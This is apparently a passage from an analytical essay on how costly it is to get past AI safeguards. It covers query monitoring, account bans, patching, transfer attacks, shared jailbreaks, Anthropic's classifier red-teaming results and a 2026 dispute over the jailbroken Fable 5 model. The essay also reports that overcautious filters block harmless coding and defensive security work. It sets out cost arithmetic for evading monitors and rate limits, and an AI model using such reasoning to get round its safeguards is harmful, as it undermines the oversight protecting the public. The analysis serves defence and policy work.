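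For example, the provider could leave sensitive biology out of its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers whose identity it has checked. Automated monitors would score every query to that model, and people would review the most suspicious ones. If the reviewers found an attempt to make a weapon, the provider would ban the customer and inform the police.

The monitors wouldn't need to be very reliable. Suppose they have a 2% chance of catching each harmful query, independently of the others, and the attacker needs 300 harmful answers. The chance of getting all 300 without being caught is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If the provider can review one query in a thousand, the monitors can raise false alarms at that rate.

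With enough attackers, one would probably get through. If 200 people tried, the chance that at least one would escape detection would be about 37%. But the provider would normally catch many attackers before one succeeded, and it could respond by tightening its checks or closing the biology model. If people tried one after another and the provider closed the model after catching three, the chance that anyone would get through first would be about 0.7%.

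This depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If a more capable model could provide everything important in three answers, the same monitors would miss the attacker 94% of the time. A capable model would also attract better-resourced attackers, such as governments, who could practise on a copy of the system or recruit people with genuine credentials. The monitors' mistakes also may not be independent. If an attacker finds a way of asking that the monitors never detect, sending 300 queries carries no more risk of being caught than sending one.

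Honest researchers would also have to put up with the checks. A student working on vaccines asks many of the same questions as someone making a weapon. If banned by mistake, the student might switch to a competitor with weaker checks, which gives providers a commercial reason to be lenient. The checks also have no effect on models that people can download and run themselves.

Cybercrime is different because the damage tends to grow with the number of queries, so a provider could let some harmful queries through and still keep the total damage low. However, the provider can't easily move programming to a separate, restricted model, since so many ordinary customers use chatbots to write code.

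Anthropic has since adopted some measures of this kind in response to the copying of its models. It has built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, and it shares technical signs of copying campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

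These measures could also make accounts more expensive for other attackers, but a campaign to copy a model is much easier to notice than most attacks. The largest such campaign Anthropic describes involved over 13 million exchanges, and an attack with 100,000 queries would be less than 1% of that size.

### Patching after a success

Once a provider has seen a successful jailbreak, it can try to block others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a few examples. They gave a language model one successful attack of each type and had it write many similar ones. They trained the filter on these, together with harmless queries so that it wouldn't block everything.

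On average across three models, the best version cut the success rate of the same types of attack by a factor of more than 240. For variants the filter hadn't seen, the factor was more than 15. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless queries than before.

Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can later recognise a successful jailbreak that it missed at the time. This seems reasonable if a slower, more careful check can review the answers. However, their test covered six types of attack and fixed variants of each, and a real attacker could respond to the patch by looking for something new.

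Combined with patching, a rate limit can also stop an attack instead of only delaying it. Suppose the 100,000-query attack builds on earlier answers, and the provider changes its filter every 30 days in a way that makes those answers useless. At 1,000 queries a day per account, the attacker needs at least four accounts to finish before the filter changes. If the filter changes every day, the attacker needs at least 100. Independent random tries don't depend on earlier answers, so a patch helps against them only if it lowers the hit rate.

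### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker can avoid most of these limits with a transfer attack, by doing the search on a substitute model and sending only the finished input to the target. If it works, the attack takes one query and triggers no flags. A stateful detector has no earlier queries to compare it with. Debenedetti and colleagues call such attacks perfectly stealthy but note that they succeed less often, because the attacker hasn't fitted them to the target.

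Chen and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in 2019, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value. Their substitute had a different design from the target but the same training images, which helped the attacker. The two methods they tried made the target mislabel 74% and 59% of images. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, the success rate was 19%.

Even a success rate of 19% can be enough for an attacker who has several images and needs only one to work. If the outcomes are independent, 15 images give a 96% chance of at least one success, and a limit of 20 queries would not prevent this.

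The developer can make transfer harder by training the target on adversarial examples from other models. In the same experiment, this reduced the success rates to 14% and 16% for any wrong label and 1% for a chosen one. The retrained model already mislabelled 14.6% of unaltered images, so the attacks aimed at any wrong label had little or no effect. But the original model mislabelled only 7.8%, so honest users would get nearly twice as many wrong answers after retraining. These rates are for small classifiers from 2019 and may be quite different for current services.

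A substitute model can also save queries when it doesn't produce a working input by itself. For example, Xu and colleagues used two substitutes to guide their attack on a CLIP model. A query limit that is low enough to stop a search from scratch may therefore be too high to stop an attacker who has a good substitute.

An attacker without a suitable substitute could train one on the target's outputs, but this also takes queries. To learn what a filter blocks, the attacker must send examples that it flags. When Chen and colleagues trained a small substitute around each image, the attack took 8,192 queries, set off 82 alarms and succeeded 14% of the time. If the service runs a model that anyone can download, the attacker can run a white-box attack on an exact copy and then use the result on the service.

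### One success shared by many users

A limit on each user's queries doesn't prevent people from sharing what they find. FAR.AI's testers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000 for the two most resistant models on its leaderboard. If someone spends $14,000 to find one and 10,000 people use it, the search costs $1.40 per person. Each of them may need only a few queries, well below any limit that ordinary customers would accept.

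Finding a jailbreak prompt may take thousands of tries, but once it is shared, other users can succeed in a few tries even if it doesn't work every time. Suppose it works on one try in five, like the prompts that Hughes and colleagues reused. If the service flags every failure and bans accounts at the seventh flag, a user still has a 79% chance of getting a harmful answer before the ban.

The damage from sharing a jailbreak depends largely on how quickly the provider finds and patches it. If 10,000 people each get one harmful answer a day and the patch takes three days, a single successful search leads to 30,000 harmful answers. The provider finds a published jailbreak sooner, so an attacker who wants it to keep working has a reason to share it only with people they trust.

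Adversarial images are usually less useful to share, because each is a changed version of a particular picture. Sharing still matters if many people want to post the same forbidden picture. A system like Blacklight could reject the copies because their fingerprints match, but it would also reject harmless pictures that many people share.

### When a limit holds

A limit on queries or flags protects a model if the attacker can't afford enough accounts to finish the search before the target changes. Suppose random attacks on a chatbot succeed once in a million attempts, and the service flags half of the attempts and bans an account at its tenth flag. Each account then gets about 20 attempts, so a success takes about 50,000 accounts on average. Those accounts would cost $13,000 at $0.26 each but $5 million at $100 each, which would deter most attackers.

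The same ban does little to protect an ordinary image classifier. An attack like RayS draws about 244 flags on a typical photograph, so a ban after ten flags means the attacker needs 25 accounts. These cost $6.50 in total if sign-up requires a phone check, and $2,500 if a stricter check raises the price to $100 per account. The stricter check might deter someone who wants to post a single picture, but probably not someone who expects to make more than $2,500 from it.

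Even the $5 million figure applies only if the attacker has to search on the target itself. If a substitute model gives them inputs that work one time in a hundred, an account has about an 18% chance of success before its tenth flag, and the average cost falls to about $560, even with the stricter check. If someone else has found a working input and shared it, the attacker may need only one account.

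## The argument in disputes over language-model safeguards

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, an AI model Anthropic had released on 9 June, because researchers had jailbroken it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so only its safeguards kept those hacking abilities from the public.

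On 12 June the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. According to Anthropic, the company was Amazon and the jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

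### What each side relied on

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. This argument infers that a given attacker will find a jailbreak from the fact that one exists, without mentioning the effort required. The officials did have some evidence about that effort, since they learned of the jailbreak within three days of the public release, which suggests that a skilled team could find it quickly. But neither side has said how many queries or hours it took.

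Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post by David Sacks, a presidential adviser. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

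In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any provider at present and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that worked. Thousands of hours of testing before the model's launch had found no universal jailbreak.

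Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new one. The UK AI Security Institute's results support this, since its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. A standard based only on whether a vulnerability exists would exclude all of those systems, however long each took to jailbreak.

Most of Anthropic's case concerned what the jailbreak produced rather than the effort it took. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic gave a copy of the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who wrote that it showed ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop.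 But administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Amazon declined to discuss the details. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account, although the company supplied much of it.

The two sides therefore also disagreed about what counts as a forbidden output. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. If a user gets one of those requests past the filter, the filter has failed, but the answer may do no damage. A wider margin makes more of these minor jailbreaks possible but makes harmful ones harder to find, so a model can become safer and still have more reported jailbreaks.

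### How the dispute ended

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had also promised to let the government test future models and their safeguards earlier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

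The new filter doesn't guarantee protection, even against the one technique it targets. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. The failures may be concentrated on a few inputs, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, we can't infer from the block rate per try how many attackers will fail.

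### What human testers found

Anthropic has published much more detailed measurements for its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are an example of evidence about how much effort an attack takes, though they don't measure how well Fable 5's filters against hacking work.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One filter checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak against a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested jailbreaks on ten forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 183 active participants over two months.

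The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break the filters, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of them got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to succeed, but only because of a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a reply.

The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. An improved version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 4,720 hours of testing were on the prototype, so the two figures don't show that one system achieved both results.

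In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had together sent about 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. At that point nobody had found one jailbreak that worked on every level.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs using eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the questions got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

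| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better one if suspicious | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

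Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The final version added only 3.5% as much computation as the first design did.

The final design has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one discovery, so it is weak evidence that the design is less vulnerable. The rate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the first design's rate. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final one accounted for at most one of their 14 discoveries. The evidence that the final design refuses little ordinary traffic is much stronger, because it comes from a month of real use.

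### What the rate means for an automated attacker

One discovery in 198,000 queries, treated as the success rate of random tries, implies that an attacker would need about 600,000 queries for a 95% chance of success. This estimate would be reasonable for an attacker who sent queries like the human testers' and was no better than they were at learning from the answers.

An automated attacker could do much better or much worse than the human testers. Their success rate per query depends on how they used their queries. If every tester had sent each prompt ten times, the rate would have been about a tenth as high, although the filter would have been no safer. A program can send thousands of poor guesses for little money, so it might succeed less often per query than a person and still get through the filter sooner and for less money.

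The queries also weren't independent. The tester who succeeded after 30 hours had presumably learned from earlier failures, so the last query was more likely to work than the first. A program would need fewer queries if it learned faster from each answer, and might never succeed if it learned nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues' results depended heavily on the attacker. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

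*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated attack beat leading classifiers, including Anthropic's, using only whether each input was blocked. Beating Anthropic's took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The attack drew many flags on accounts that were exempt from bans.

Banning ordinary accounts at every tenth flag could add several thousand dollars to the cost of such a search, because the attacker would have to keep buying new ones.

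The time to the first discovery can also be misleading, because it leaves out the hours spent by testers who failed. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the successful tester's 30 hours would cost $3,000, while all 1,736 hours of testing would cost about $174,000. The larger figure is a better estimate of what an average group of testers would spend per success. A government that can hire the best testers would probably pay closer to $3,000.

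The rate per thousand queries is most useful for comparing filters that similar people have tested under the same rules. Even these comparisons are rough, because the bounty terms, some of the questions and the guarded model changed between tests. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the number of queries needed, but no number of failed attempts by human testers can show that a better attacker would also fail.

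### Demanding a guarantee

Some people want a guarantee that nobody can get around a model's safeguards. A measurement of how hard a model is to attack can go out of date as soon as someone invents a better method, and a single jailbreak can be shared with thousands of people. If the worst outcome is bad enough, even a small chance of it may be too much. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* points out that Amodei himself said in 2023 that a jailbreak could be a matter of life or death.

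The article warns of difficult talks if the government insists on "unhackable" models, since nobody knows how to make one. Sacks described a narrower demand, to fix one reported jailbreak. That is achievable, but it doesn't prevent other jailbreaks.

In principle, a safeguard could be guaranteed even if jailbreaks exist, by proving that finding one takes more queries than any attacker could send, as with the digital-signature backdoors. Nobody has such a proof for a chatbot's safeguards, and testing can't replace it. In practice, demanding a guarantee means keeping the model from the public or removing the dangerous ability. That may be the right policy for some abilities, but a government that wants it should say so instead of setting a condition that no company can meet.

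### Accepting a measured cost

Anthropic's approach is to release a model if harmful jailbreaks require enough resources and the company can respond quickly when someone finds one. This standard allows regulators to distinguish between models that all have jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores four things:

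- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort and how many retries it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can get hold of it

Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. But it only rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found. To decide whether to release a model, a regulator also needs to estimate how much effort it would take to find the next one, and decide how much is enough. The proposal doesn't set such a threshold.

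Companies also have a commercial interest in low estimates of risk, so outside testing matters. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The same department had imposed the controls, so the government may have been using more than one standard.

### Restricting who has access

A provider can also offer its most capable model only to people it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to do the same with GPT-5.6. With fewer users, the provider can check identities and review suspicious queries more thoroughly, so an attacker can't simply buy another account.

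The US controls mostly hurt defenders. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in one release of Firefox. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Stokel-Walker that banks and other critical services should be scanning their systems with the best AI available, and that weakening allies' defences harms US security too. He compared the controls with US limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which the government later loosened.

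Moussouris argues that overcautious safeguards do similar harm, because the software flaws remain while defenders find it harder to look for them. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls. They said that rival models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the reported results. If so, the restriction did little to stop attackers, who could use those models instead.

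Vetting can also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 outsiders used information from a data breach to gain access to an earlier, restricted version of Mythos.
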